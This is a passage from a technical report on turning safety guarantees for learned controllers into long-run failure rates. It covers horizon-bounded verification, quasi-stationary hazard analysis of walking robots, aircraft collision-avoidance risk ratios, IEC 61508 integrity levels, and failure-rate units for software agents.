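A longer horizon makes the implied failure rate less pessimistic, because the analyst assumes the worst starting state less often. With both working states in the robot's set, a three-step bound implies one fall in 23 steps, a 100-step bound implies one in 393, and a 1,000-step bound implies one in 731. As the horizon grows further, the implied rate approaches the robot's long-run hazard, which the analyst can calculate from an eigenvalue of the robot's table of step probabilities.

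Longer horizons require more computation. Tkachev and Abate note that the error of existing grid-based methods grows linearly with the horizon. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) derives an error bound for its own grid method that also grows linearly. Keeping the error constant over ten times as many steps requires cells a tenth as wide, which means 10,000 times as many cells for a system with four state variables.

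Training can make controllers easier to verify. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) trains a collection of controllers and selects one according to the initial state, which significantly lengthens the horizon it can verify for large sets of initial states. It also saves computation by exploiting how little a controller changes between training updates. An agent that switches between such controllers over a year must still end each window in a state from which one of them has been verified.

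Another approach is to find a set of states that the agent rarely or never leaves. Gao and colleagues compute sets in which a suitable controller can keep the system for N steps with at least a chosen probability ε, starting from any state in the set. If such a set contains no failure states, p + q is at most 1 − ε for a window of N steps. Their algorithm starts with a candidate set and removes every state from which the probability is below ε. Removing states can lower the probability for those that remain, so the algorithm recalculates and repeats until it has no more states to remove. For systems with finitely many states and actions, it always stops and finds the largest suitable set within the candidate, although that set may be empty. This requirement is stricter than the return condition, which lets the agent leave the set during a window if it returns by the end.

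If ε is 1 for a single step, the set is invariant, and both p and q are zero for any number of windows. Several methods look for such sets in systems with neural controllers. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) covers linear systems whose controllers divide the state space into regions and follow a linear rule in each. It shows that a set is invariant if the system does not move outwards at certain points on the set's boundary. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) covers networks with random weights. Its method trains a second network to define a candidate set, then uses a verifier to check that the set is invariant and safe.

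A guarantee that a system will stay safe forever can fail if the model is slightly wrong. Tkachev and Abate take a system that can stay safe forever and add a random jump, which occurs with small probability δ at each step and may land outside the safe set. However small δ is, the probability of staying safe forever becomes zero.

### Checking and steering a running agent

Operators can also enforce the return condition during operation. At the end of each window, a monitor compares the agent's state with the verified start set and stops or resets the agent if that state is outside the set. The bound q then limits how often the agent is interrupted. If the robot's set contains only the steady state, resetting it after every window that ends in a wobble reduces its falls to one in about 1,370 steps, but requires a reset about every 245 steps. This method works only if the agent can be interrupted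 safely, as a program that edits files usually can but an aircraft in flight cannot.

A more flexible monitor would calculate a new bound from the current state and let the agent continue only if the bound was low enough. MOSAIC took half an hour of computing to analyze CartPole, about 13,000 times as long as a window of 0.14 seconds. That analysis covers a whole region of states, and a single exactly known state is far easier to check. But sensors measure the state with some error, and the result has to be ready before the window begins, so the monitor must start from a prediction of where the agent will be, which is again a region.

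*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) describes the same conflict in controller design. A controller that considers only the next instant can act quickly, but small probabilities of leaving the safe region add up over time. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and the resulting delay in its reactions can also be dangerous.

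Their solution is to calculate the long-term risk in advance. For each state, they compute F, the probability of staying safe for the next H units of time. While the system runs, the controller looks only at how its next action would change F. If the target is a safety probability of 1 − ε, the action has to satisfy

expected rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε))

where α is a positive constant in their experiments. When F is above the target, it may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets. At the target it may not fall on average, and below the target it has to rise. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, prove that if F starts above the target and every action satisfies this condition, the expected value of F never drops below the target. The reason is that whenever the average reaches 1 − ε, its rate of change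 is zero or positive, so it cannot cross that level.

The method was tested on a simulated system with one state variable, x, which starts at 3 and is safe while it is at least 1. Random noise constantly disturbs x. The test used ε = 0.1 and H = 10 and compared the new controller with three existing methods that consider only the immediate future. Each controller took the riskiest action its safety condition allowed, so that the test would measure the conditions themselves. The new controller kept the expected safety probability close to 0.9, while the other three let it fall well below that.

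A second version of the system contained a trap. Once x fell to 1.5, which is still safe, control inputs stopped having any effect and the system drifted towards failure. The expected safety probability dropped to 0 under the three other methods and stayed near 0.8 under the new one, short of the 0.9 target. The new method probably fell short because the theorem assumes that an action satisfying the condition is always available, and no action has any effect inside the trap.

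The method keeps the risk of each successive window steady without requiring the agent to return to a fixed set of states. A risk that is tolerable for one window can still be too high over a year. The guarantee covers any window from time t to t + H, averaged over the states the system may have reached by time t. An analyst can therefore add the risks of successive windows but cannot use the product formula. With ε = 0.1 per window, the sum reaches 1 after ten windows. If H were ten seconds, the guarantee would allow about 316,000 windows with a failure in a year.

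A much smaller ε would solve this in principle. But Wang and colleagues estimate F from 10,000 simulated runs at a time, and ordinary sampling with that many runs cannot show that the failure probability is below about 3 in 10,000. The controller also needs accurate knowledge of the current state and a correct model of the system, including the size of the noise.

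## When a long-run failure rate exists

A step-bounded result depends on the starting state, so the balancing robot's three-step probabilities could only place its failure rate between one fall in 23 steps and one in 1,368. In many systems, the effect of the starting state fades as the run continues. All runs that have not failed then have the same probability of failing at the next step, and an analyst can calculate that probability from the model without choosing a horizon.

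### The quasi-stationary distribution

To find this hazard, the analyst deletes the failure state's row and column from the table of one-step probabilities. Each row of the remaining matrix, Q, adds up to 1 minus the probability of failing at the next step from that state.

Suppose the starting state is random, with probabilities μ over the working states. Then μ is a quasi-stationary distribution if the systems that survive a step have the same distribution after it as before:

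μQ = γμ

One step multiplies every probability by the same number γ, so γ is the probability of surviving that step. The survivors' distribution has not changed, so the probability of surviving the next step is also γ. The probability of surviving n steps is therefore γⁿ, as *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) notes, and the hazard is 1 − γ at every step. The number γ is the largest eigenvalue of Q.

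A real system rarely starts in this distribution, but it may settle into it. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) gives a sufficient condition for systems with finitely many states: after some fixed time, a survivor could be in any working state, whichever one it started from. Under this condition, there is only one quasi-stationary distribution, survivors converge to it from every starting state, and their hazard converges to 1 − γ. The same theory may explain why death rates in some populations level off at advanced ages.

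### A three-state example

Consider an invented system with these probabilities for each step:

| From | To nominal | To degraded | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Degraded | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The eigenvalues of Q are 0.999804 and 0.490196, the roots of γ² − 1.49γ + 0.4901 = 0. The long-run hazard is 1 − 0.999804 = 0.000196 per step. In the quasi-stationary distribution, 98.04% of survivors are nominal and 1.96% are degraded. Only degraded systems can fail at the next step, each with probability 0.01, so the hazard is again 0.0196 × 0.01 = 0.000196.

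The expected number of steps to failure is called the mean first passage time. Writing it as N from the nominal state and D from the degraded state, we have

- N = 1 + 0.99N + 0.01D
- D = 1 + 0.49N + 0.50D

The solution is N = 5,100 and D = 5,000. Starting in a degraded state shortens the expected life by only 2%, because most degraded systems recover.

A two-step check estimates the long-run failure rate poorly. From nominal, the system can fail within two steps only by degrading and then failing at once, which has probability 0.0001. Dividing by two gives an estimated hazard of 0.00005 per step, about a quarter of the long-run rate. From degraded, the two-step failure probability is 0.015, so a worst case over both states gives 0.0075 per step, about 38 times the long-run rate.

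The hazard at individual steps shows where these errors come from:

| Step | Hazard after a nominal start | Hazard after a degraded start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.000100 | 0.00505 |
| 3 | 0.000149 | 0.00259 |
| 5 | 0.000185 | 0.000773 |
| 8 | 0.000195 | 0.000264 |
| 13 | 0.000196 | 0.000198 |

The hazard rises from one starting state and falls from the other, although the system itself does not change during the run. *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001) describes a similar fall in medical data, where death rates are high just after a heart attack and then drop sharply. Statisticians often explain this drop by assuming that some patients are frailer than others, but it would also happen if all patients were alike and began close to death.

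Averaging over a longer horizon removes the error slowly. The average hazard comes within 10% of the long-run value after 20 steps from a nominal start, but takes about 1,000 steps from a degraded start, because the degraded start adds a one-time risk of about 2%, as much as 98 steps of settled operation. The hazard at the last step of the horizon approaches the long-run value much faster. After 13 steps it is within 1% of that value from either start, while the average from a degraded start is still more than eight times the long-run value. An analyst can calculate the last step's hazard from the failure probabilities for 12 and 13 steps, but only if both are exact, because the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the hazard.

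### How quickly the start stops mattering

The second eigenvalue determines how quickly the hazard settles. In the example, the difference between the current hazard and its long-run value is multiplied at each step by about 0.490196 / 0.999804, or 0.49. The hazard therefore settles within about a dozen steps, and the system then runs for thousands more.

Saglam and Byl (2018), in *First Passage Value*, compare the two time scales with a single ratio:

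(1 − largest eigenvalue) / (1 − size of second eigenvalue)

A value near zero means that the system's state stops depending on where it started long before the system fails. The three-state example has a value of 0.0004. Saglam and Byl also model a traveller who moves at random among eight European cities until reaching Istanbul. The ratio is 0.37, and the expected journey ranges from 1.3 days for a start in Athens to 10.7 for a start in Madrid, so the overall figure of 7.5 days is not accurate for either city. When Saglam and Byl give Paris a population of a billion, so that the traveller nearly always stays there, the ratio falls to about 0.0001 and the expected journey is close to 10,800 days from most of the cities.

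If failure usually comes before settling, the long-run rate may exist mathematically but rarely be observed. Méléard and Villemonais give an example in which a population moves among 100 possible sizes and a catastrophe can wipe it out. When the catastrophe rate is low, the distribution of sizes among survivors settles while almost every population is still alive. When the rate is 500 times higher, only about 3 in 10 million populations survive until the distribution has settled to the same degree. Catastrophes are equally likely at every size in this example, so the hazard is constant even before settling. In a system whose risk depends on its state, operators would see mainly the hazards of the early steps.

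### Walking machines

Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, applied the eigenvalue method to simulated walkers on uneven ground. They call such a walker metastable because it can keep going for a very long time but will eventually fall.

Byl and Tedrake's simplest model is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim that rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. The slope averages 8 degrees and changes randomly at each step, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The wheel fails when it is too slow to complete another step. Its state is its rotation speed as a spoke passes the vertical. Byl and Tedrake divided this speed into 250 values and, for each one, calculated the next speed on 601 possible slopes. For the working states, the resulting matrix has a largest eigenvalue of 0.999998446, which corresponds to about 643,600 steps before failure. The next eigenvalue is about 0.5,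 so the influence of the starting speed roughly halves at every step. Most failures occur suddenly from ordinary speeds, so a monitor that checks for slow rolling would miss them.

The second model has two stiff legs joined at the hip. On slopes that average 4 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, one version takes about 180,000 steps before falling, while another, with its mass distributed differently, takes about 20. On a perfectly even slope, both would walk forever from a suitable start.

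Byl and Tedrake also added motors to the walker and computed a controller that maximises the expected number of steps before failure. When the height of the ground varied from step to step with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the walker averaged 76 steps. It averaged 12,000 when the controller was also given the height of the next step. The long-run failure rate therefore depends on the combination of walker, controller, sensors and terrain.

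### Learned walking policies

The grid of 250 speeds works because the wheel has one state variable. A walker with a torso and jointed legs has many more, and a full grid would be too large to compute. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (Talele and Byl, 2019) covers only the states that the walker reaches. The method starts from one state, recorded as the left foot lands, and simulates one gait cycle for each push that might disturb the walker. If the state at the next landing is close to one already on the list, the two are treated as the same. Otherwise the new state is added to the list and the simulations are repeated from there, until no new states appear.

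They tested two neural controllers for a simulated two-legged walker, one trained without pushes and one trained with them. In 60% of gait cycles, the walker received one of four brief pushes of 1,000 newtons. The controller trained without pushes reached 28,757 distinct states and fell after about 32 gait cycles on average. The controller trained with pushes reached 857 states and lasted about 10,467 cycles. The failure rate depends heavily on the operational profile: when the share of cycles with a push fell from 60% to 20%, the first controller's average rose from 32 cycles to 117.

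Another of their tests shows that verifying disturbances one at a time can miss failures. The calculated time to failure was infinite under two types of forward push at 600 newtons, and also under two types of backward push. When all four could occur, the walker fell after 32,260 steps on average. A backward push can evidently be dangerous in states that only a forward push produces, so adding the separate failure rates, both zero, underestimates the combined rate.

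These figures are estimates, because treating nearby states as identical changes the system slightly, and the error can go in either direction. Gillen and Byl (2020), in *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured the error for a simulated one-legged hopper with a learned linear controller. The eigenvalue method predicted 110.2 steps before a fall, while 2,500 simulated runs averaged 85. The runs had a standard deviation of 80 steps, so the standard error of their average is 1.6, too small for chance to explain the difference. The prediction moved towards the simulated value as the mesh became finer. Gillen and Byl expect the eigenvalue formula to be more accurate for more stable systems, but simulating those systems becomes too slow to check this. Even where the formula is accurate for the mesh, the error from the mesh itself remains.

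Gillen and Byl also trained the controller to keep its movements within a smaller part of the state space. Halving the cell width then multiplied the number of cells by about 9, compared with 14 for ordinary training. For a full grid over the hopper's 12 state variables, the factor would be 4,096.

### Systems with no single rate

Some systems have several long-lived modes. Suppose half the copies of an agent run in a mode with a hazard of 0.001 per task, the other half run in a mode with a hazard of 0.00001, and no copy ever switches. The average hazard starts at about 0.0005 and falls towards 0.00001 as the riskier copies fail, while the hazard of each copy stays constant. The quasi-stationary distribution is no longer unique, and *Quasi-stationary distributions for reducible absorbing Markov chains in discrete time* identifies all of them for chains whose working states do not all lead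 to one another. If copies switch modes once in a million tasks, there is a single long-run rate of about 0.000011 per task. The average hazard of the surviving copies takes about 10,000 tasks to settle at that rate, which is ten times the average life of a copy in the riskier mode.

Regular cycles also prevent the hazard from settling. When Byl and Tedrake had a walker cross the same seven metres of ground repeatedly, they found a group of eigenvalues almost equal in magnitude to the largest. The walker's likely state then depends on its position in the lap, and its hazard can rise and fall with each lap. The hazard averaged over whole laps is still a usable failure rate.

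Slow wear is more troublesome because it moves in only one direction. Aalen and Gjessing observe that processes with a clear direction towards failure tend to have rising hazards. Suppose a part passes through ten stages of wear, with a 1% chance each day of moving to the next, and fails when it leaves the tenth. Its average life is 1,000 days. The eigenvalue method gives a long-run hazard of 1% per day, because parts that survive long enough are nearly all in the last stage. But the chance of failing within the first 100 days is less than one in ten million, and the hazard at 1,000 days is only about 0.27% per day. An operator who replaces the part every year needs the hazard at each age, because the long-run value would greatly overstate the risk.

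Unbounded noise makes failure certain in many models, but the failure rate can still vary widely. Benallegue, Laumond and Berthoz (2020), in *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics*, simulated a walker on ground with Gaussian variation in slope. Any such variation makes an eventual fall certain. At a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, the walker averaged 23 steps before falling with a rigid neck and several million when it kept its head level.

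A system that is certain to fail may not have a constant failure rate. Méléard and Villemonais discuss populations in which each individual leaves exactly one descendant on average. These populations are certain to die out, but their expected time to extinction is infinite and they have no quasi-stationary distribution. This can happen because the population has no maximum size, so the theorem for finitely many states does not apply.

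For a system that can never fail, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the long-run rate is zero. If only some runs are permanently safe, the hazard falls towards zero as the others fail. The expected time to failure is then infinite even if half of all runs fail in the first minute, so it is useless as a measure of risk. A small change to the system can also make a zero rate positive, as Tkachev and Abate showed with a random jump. Both of Byl and Tedrake's two-legged walkers can go on forever on an even slope, so their performance there does not predict that one will last 9,000 times as long as the other once the slope varies by half a degree.

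### What a verifier would have to compute

A verifier could calculate a long-run failure rate from the largest eigenvalue or the expected time to failure. It could also add a restart after every failure and calculate the long-run average number of failures per step. PRISM, a widely used tool for checking probabilistic models, can compute expected times and long-run averages for finite Markov chains.

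The eigenvalue and the restart average can differ. Volovoi (2017), in *Correcting for Non-Markovian Asymptotic Effects Using Markovian Representation*, considers a system with two identical parts that works as long as at least one of them does. Each working part fails at a rate of 1 per unit of time, and repair proceeds at the same rate. The eigenvalue gives a system failure rate of 0.586, while the restart average gives 0.5, which is lower because every new run begins with both parts working and so includes a safe early period. An insurer covering a system that operators restart this way needs the 0.5 figure. The difference is small when repair is much faster than failure, and in the three-state example it is less than 0.1%.

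These methods give exact answers for a finite chain, but proofs about neural controllers have to rely on bounds. A barrier certificate, the danger score B described earlier, can provide one. If the expected score rises by at most c per step and the score is at least 1 at failure, the expected number of steps to failure from a start x₀ is at least (1 − B(x₀)) / c. In the three-state example, scores of 0 for nominal, 1/51 for degraded and 1 for failed satisfy the conditions with c = 1/5,100, so the bound from nominal is exactly 5,100 steps. This argument doesn't depend on a horizon, so a certificate with a small c is already a proof about the long-run rate.

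Such bounds are hard to tighten because they must hold in every state the system could ever reach, whereas a seven-step analysis covers only the states reachable in seven steps. In the three-state example, if the verifier's regions are too coarse to separate nominal from degraded, the bound has to treat the system as degraded at every step. The hazard bound is then 0.01, which is 51 times too high.

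Estimating the rate without proof also takes a lot of computation. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Legged Locomotion Using Unscented Transformation* (Er and Ankaralı, 2022) reports that simulating one step of a two-legged walker with five segments takes up to half a second, so a million simulations can take more than five days on one processor. A full mesh for this walker would need ten dimensions. To reduce the computation, the paper's method simulates a few chosen disturbances from each state and assumes that the next state follows a Gaussian distribution. That assumption may be adequate for typical steps, but rare falls depend on the extremes of the distribution, where the assumption is least reliable.

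Byl and Tedrake suggest using reinforcement learning to estimate the expected number of steps instead. This could work on a real robot without a model, but it would also produce an estimate rather than a bound.

Very low failure rates are also hard to compute. Beyond about 10¹⁴ steps to failure, Byl and Tedrake's software could no longer distinguish the eigenvalue from 1. A flight controller that acts 50 times a second and must fail no more than once in a billion hours needs to average at least 1.8 × 10¹⁴ steps between failures, so the same calculation could not measure its failure rate.

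If a language-model agent's context keeps growing, the agent never returns to an earlier state, so its hazard may not converge to a constant value.

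## From failures per encounter to failures per hour

The eigenvalue method gives a hazard per step for an agent that runs without interruption. But an aircraft's collision avoidance system doesn't need to act for most of a flight, and the guarantee that Katz and colleagues proved applies only once another aircraft is about to pass close by. To convert such a guarantee into an hourly rate, an analyst must also know how often these encounters begin and in which situations, neither of which can be learned from a proof about the controller.

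### The operational profile

Suppose episodes of type i begin λᵢ times per hour, and each ends in failure with probability pᵢ. The expected number of failures per hour is

failure rate = Σᵢ λᵢpᵢ = λ · Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ

where λ is the total rate of episodes and wᵢ is the share that belongs to type i. These shares form the operational profile, the distribution of situations the agent meets in actual use.

Unlike the chaining argument, this formula can average over starting situations. How an aircraft encounter starts depends mainly on the surrounding traffic rather than on how the previous encounter ended, so averaging is valid if the shares are accurate. An analyst who does not know the shares can get an upper bound by using the highest pᵢ for every episode.

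### Encounter models and the risk ratio

For aircraft, the shares come from an encounter model, a probabilistic description of how aircraft behave near one another. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that developers search radar recordings for encounters and fit two networks of linked probabilities, one for how an encounter begins and one for how the aircraft's movements change from moment to moment. Developers can then generate as many artificial encounters as they need and skip the uneventful hours in between. EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) used simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

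Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used such a model to test TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. The model drew on nine months of US radar data covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. Without TCAS, about 0.3% of encounters ended in a near mid-air collision.

The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near miss with the collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) reports that international standards require a ratio of at most 0.18 when only one aircraft has a system and 0.04 when both do. In the US model, TCAS version 7.1 achieved 0.123 with one aircraft equipped and 0.016 with both. If both aircraft had it but one pilot ignored its instructions, the ratio rose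 to 0.096.

A low risk ratio does not guarantee a low failure rate. Against aircraft without TCAS, TCAS version 7.1 had a lower risk ratio in the US model (0.123) than in a European one (0.221), but encounters were seven times as frequent in the United States. If every encounter were with an aircraft without TCAS, these figures would imply about 6 near misses per million flight hours in the United States and 1.4 in Europe.

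Correcting for a different profile is also difficult. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the US and European ratios to climbing and descending aircraft, which are harder for TCAS to track and more common in the European model. For version 7.0, the US ratio was 0.108 when the other aircraft flew level and 0.161 when it was climbing or descending. Reweighting these two figures to match the European mix gives at most about 0.14, but the European model gave 0.23. The profiles must therefore differ in other ways that affect the ratio, and an insurer who adjusted only for climbing and descending aircraft would still underestimate the European ratio.

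### Converting the collision avoidance bound

The worst-case bound from Katz and colleagues was 0.0605 per encounter. Espindle and colleagues give one encounter per 61.3 flight hours in the United States and one per 431.5 in Europe. The table shows the bound multiplied by each of these rates and by an invented round figure of one encounter per 100 hours. An airliner might fly 3,000 hours in a year.

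| Encounters per flight hour | Bound on near misses per flight hour | Bound for 3,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0023 (Europe) | 0.00014 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 (invented) | 0.0006 | 1.8 |
| 0.0163 (United States) | 0.00099 | 3.0 |

These products are valid bounds only if "encounter" has the same meaning in the proof and the radar study, and the meaning differs slightly. In the proof, the aircraft always come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The radar search selected pairs that would roughly trigger a TCAS instruction, and some of those pass much farther apart horizontally. This difference makes the bounds in the table too pessimistic.

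Other differences could make it too optimistic. The search looked only for encounters that TCAS should be able to resolve between two aircraft, with at least one under air traffic control, so it left out some dangerous situations. An encounter can also begin late, because an aircraft turns suddenly or the sensors miss it. The controller then has less than the 40 seconds that the proof assumes, and the bound no longer applies.

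The bound of 0.0605 is also 20 times the average probability of a near miss without any collision avoidance system. A reader who took the table at face value would conclude that installing the system makes flying more dangerous. A more useful conversion would weight the bound for each starting situation by how often encounters begin in it. Katz and colleagues already calculate a bound for every cell of the state space, so an analyst would need only the weights. The result would depend on the encounter model as well as the proof.

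Katz, Moss and colleagues put the probability that a near miss ends in a collision below 0.1. In the US simulations, when both aircraft had TCAS 7.1 and both pilots followed it, there were about 8 near misses per 10 million flight hours, which implies fewer than about one collision per 12.5 million hours. For comparison, jet airliners worldwide have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and US general aviation, mostly smaller private aircraft, has about one per 4 million. The simulated upper bound lies between these two rates, which is plausible for a model that includes both kinds of traffic.

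### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation's best-known safety requirement is a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, averaged over a flight of mean duration. The FAA applies it separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The rules also prohibit any single failure from causing such a condition. The FAA treats the number as a guideline that provides only part of the evidence for approval.

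A blog post by Pike quotes the computer scientist John Rushby's explanation of the figure. A fleet of 100 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If ten subsystems each have ten potentially catastrophic failures, and each of these 100 failures has a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet is about one. The required rate therefore depends on the size of the fleet and the number of ways to fail, and a much larger fleet of agents would need a lower rate to have as few accidents.

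If one near miss in ten becomes a collision, then at the US encounter rate the collision avoidance bound allows about 10⁻⁴ collisions per flight hour, which is 100,000 times the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹. Under the same assumptions, meeting that limit would require a near-miss probability of at most 6 in 10 million per encounter. The comparison is approximate because the FAA's figure concerns failures and errors, whereas a near miss can happen when all the equipment works as designed.

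Analysts have made a similar comparison for a real defect in TCAS version 7, which sometimes failed to reverse a climb or descend instruction when an encounter was getting worse. MITRE, a US research organisation, estimated that one type of this failure occurred 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour in Europe and led to a collision with probability 0.0046, which gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour. The estimated failure rate came from only a few cases, so its 95% confidence interval covered a 30-fold range. Using newer recordings, EUROCONTROL estimated that the reversal problem and a confusing spoken instruction together created a collision risk of 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, about ten times the tolerable rate for catastrophic equipment hazards. Version 7.1 addressed both problems.

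### Failure on demand and failure per hour in IEC 61508

Outside aviation, the international standard IEC 61508 sets requirements for electronic safety systems. It uses different measures for systems that act rarely and systems that act often. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) lists three modes:

- **Low demand:** the system acts only on demand, at most once a year.
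- **High demand:** the system acts only on demand, more than once a year.
- **Continuous:** the system keeps equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

The standard measures low-demand systems by their average probability of failure on demand, and the other two by dangerous failures per hour. It defines four safety integrity levels (SIL), with bands that Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, reproduces in its documentation:

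| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000. Since a year has 8,766 hours, they describe nearly the same failure rate when there is one demand a year. Suppose a controller fails on 0.5% of demands, which is in the SIL 2 band. At one demand a year, it fails about 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, also in the SIL 2 band. At 100 demands a year, it fails about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1.

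An engineer can also work backwards from a tolerable rate of hazardous events. That rate and the demand rate determine the required probability of failure on demand, as the automation company Omron explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*. In the other modes, the rate of dangerous failures per hour equals the rate of hazardous events.

The distinction exists because a broken part stays broken until someone repairs it. Suppose a shutdown valve breaks once in 100,000 hours on average and an annual test reveals any hidden fault. The valve is broken about 4.4% of the time. With one demand a day, multiplying that fraction by the number of demands would predict 16 accidents a year. But the valve breaks only about 0.09 times a year, and if the first accident leads to a repair, the accident rate cannot be higher than that. An earlier version of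 the rule, which Omron also describes, therefore limited low-demand mode to systems with no more than two demands per test.

A learned controller usually fails because of the situation it is in, and it isn't repaired unless someone retrains it. Every encounter is another chance to fail, so the expected number of failures keeps growing with the number of encounters.

The choice of mode also depends on what counts as a demand. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) reports one resolution advisory, the instruction to climb, descend or level off, per 7,250 flight hours in the busiest European airspace. An airplane that flies 3,000 hours a year would receive about 0.4 a year, which is low demand. If each encounter in the older European model counts as a demand, the same airplane has about seven a year, which is high demand. The two figures come from different years and areas, but much of the 17-fold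 difference probably comes from the different definitions of a demand.

### Episodes that the agent causes

The conversion assumes that the encounter rate depends only on the agent's surroundings, but the agent's own behaviour can change it. According to EUROCONTROL, most resolution advisories occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off at its assigned altitude. A fast climb towards that altitude can trigger one even when both crews are following their instructions. An autopilot that climbs more gently would have fewer encounters of this kind, so an encounter rate measured with one autopilot may be wrong for another.

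Software agents can create work for themselves. Suppose each task leads an agent to start r further tasks on average, for example to correct its own mistakes. Each original task produces 1/(1 − r) tasks in total. If r is 0.5, the agent performs twice as many tasks as its users requested, and if r is 0.9, it performs ten times as many. An insurer who counts only the users' requests would underestimate the exposure by the same factor.

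The rate of episodes can also affect the probability of failure in each one. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (Chen, Evans and colleagues, 2023) studies a learned controller that keeps air taxis apart. Such controllers can give wrong instructions when traffic is denser than in training, so the system delays departures to limit the density. If doubling the traffic doubled both the encounters per flight hour and the chance of failure in each, there would be four times as many failures per flight hour.

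Chen and colleagues simulate the whole flow of traffic and count near misses per flight hour, so they don't need a separate encounter rate. They multiply the result by 0.005 for the effect of ACAS X, which they do not simulate, and by another 0.005 for the probability that a near miss becomes a collision. The ACAS X factor comes from another study's encounters, and using it for different traffic could introduce a large error, since the TCAS ratio nearly doubled between the US and European models.

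### Overlapping episodes

A proof about one approaching aircraft does not cover an encounter with two, because climbing away from one may bring the airplane closer to the other. ACAS X scores each possible manoeuvre against every nearby aircraft separately, then chooses the one with the best worst-case score. Its decision may therefore differ from the one it would make for either aircraft alone, so adding the failure probabilities for each aircraft alone does not give a valid bound.

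Such overlaps are rare but too frequent to ignore. If encounters began at random at the US rate and lasted 40 seconds, another would begin during about one in 5,500 of them. That is 3 overlaps per million flight hours, or 3,000 times the rate of one per billion flight hours. Real encounters cluster in busy airspace, so the true figure is probably higher.

The US encounter model includes only pairs of aircraft. Espindle and colleagues also recreated recorded encounters around Boston to check how a new TCAS instruction would affect other aircraft nearby. A third aircraft was within 10 nautical miles and 10,000 feet in two-thirds of the encounters that the change would affect. The simulations produced no additional advisories involving third aircraft, but they could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded cases.

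A software agent that works on several tasks at once has the same problem if the tasks share files or accounts. A proof that covers each task separately does not rule out failures that occur when one task changes a file another is using.

### Choosing a unit for software agents

For controllers that run continuously, time is the natural unit. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, describe control cycles that last tens of milliseconds and failures that occur every few thousand hours. On the longer time scale, operation can be treated as continuous, so they use failures per hour instead of per cycle.

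When a system operates in separate missions, such as flights, the choice between a per-mission and a per-hour rate can determine which system looks safer. EUROCONTROL reports one resolution advisory per 3,000 flights for short- and medium-haul airplanes and one per 1,050 flights for long-haul airplanes. Long-haul airplanes therefore receive nearly three times as many advisories per flight. But if short- and medium-haul flights last 1.5 hours on average and long-haul flights last 8, the short- and medium-haul airplanes receive nearly twice as many per hour.

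Failure rates for software agents have even more possible denominators. Suppose two agents each complete the same 1,000 tasks. Agent A fails 10 times and uses 10,000 tool calls, 40 million tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) and 100 hours. Agent B fails 20 times and uses 40,000 tool calls, 25 million tokens and 500 hours.

| Failures per | Agent A | Agent B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
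| 100 tasks | 1 | 2 | A |
| 1,000 tool calls | 1 | 0.5 | B |
| Million tokens | 0.25 | 0.8 | A |
| 100 agent-hours | 10 | 4 | B |

For a customer with a fixed amount of work, failures per task is the relevant rate, and agent A is safer. If both ran all year without idle time, A would fail about 877 times and B about 351 times, but A would complete five times as many tasks. Tokens and hours don't measure the work done. A developer could lower the failure rate per token by making an agent write more, and faster hardware would raise the rate per hour even if the agent made the same decisions.

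Tasks are a better unit, but their difficulty varies between customers. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of routine tasks and 2% of payments. It would fail on about 0.2% of tasks for a customer with 5% payments, and about 1% for a customer with 50% payments. An insurer who charged both the same price per task would overcharge the first or undercharge the second.

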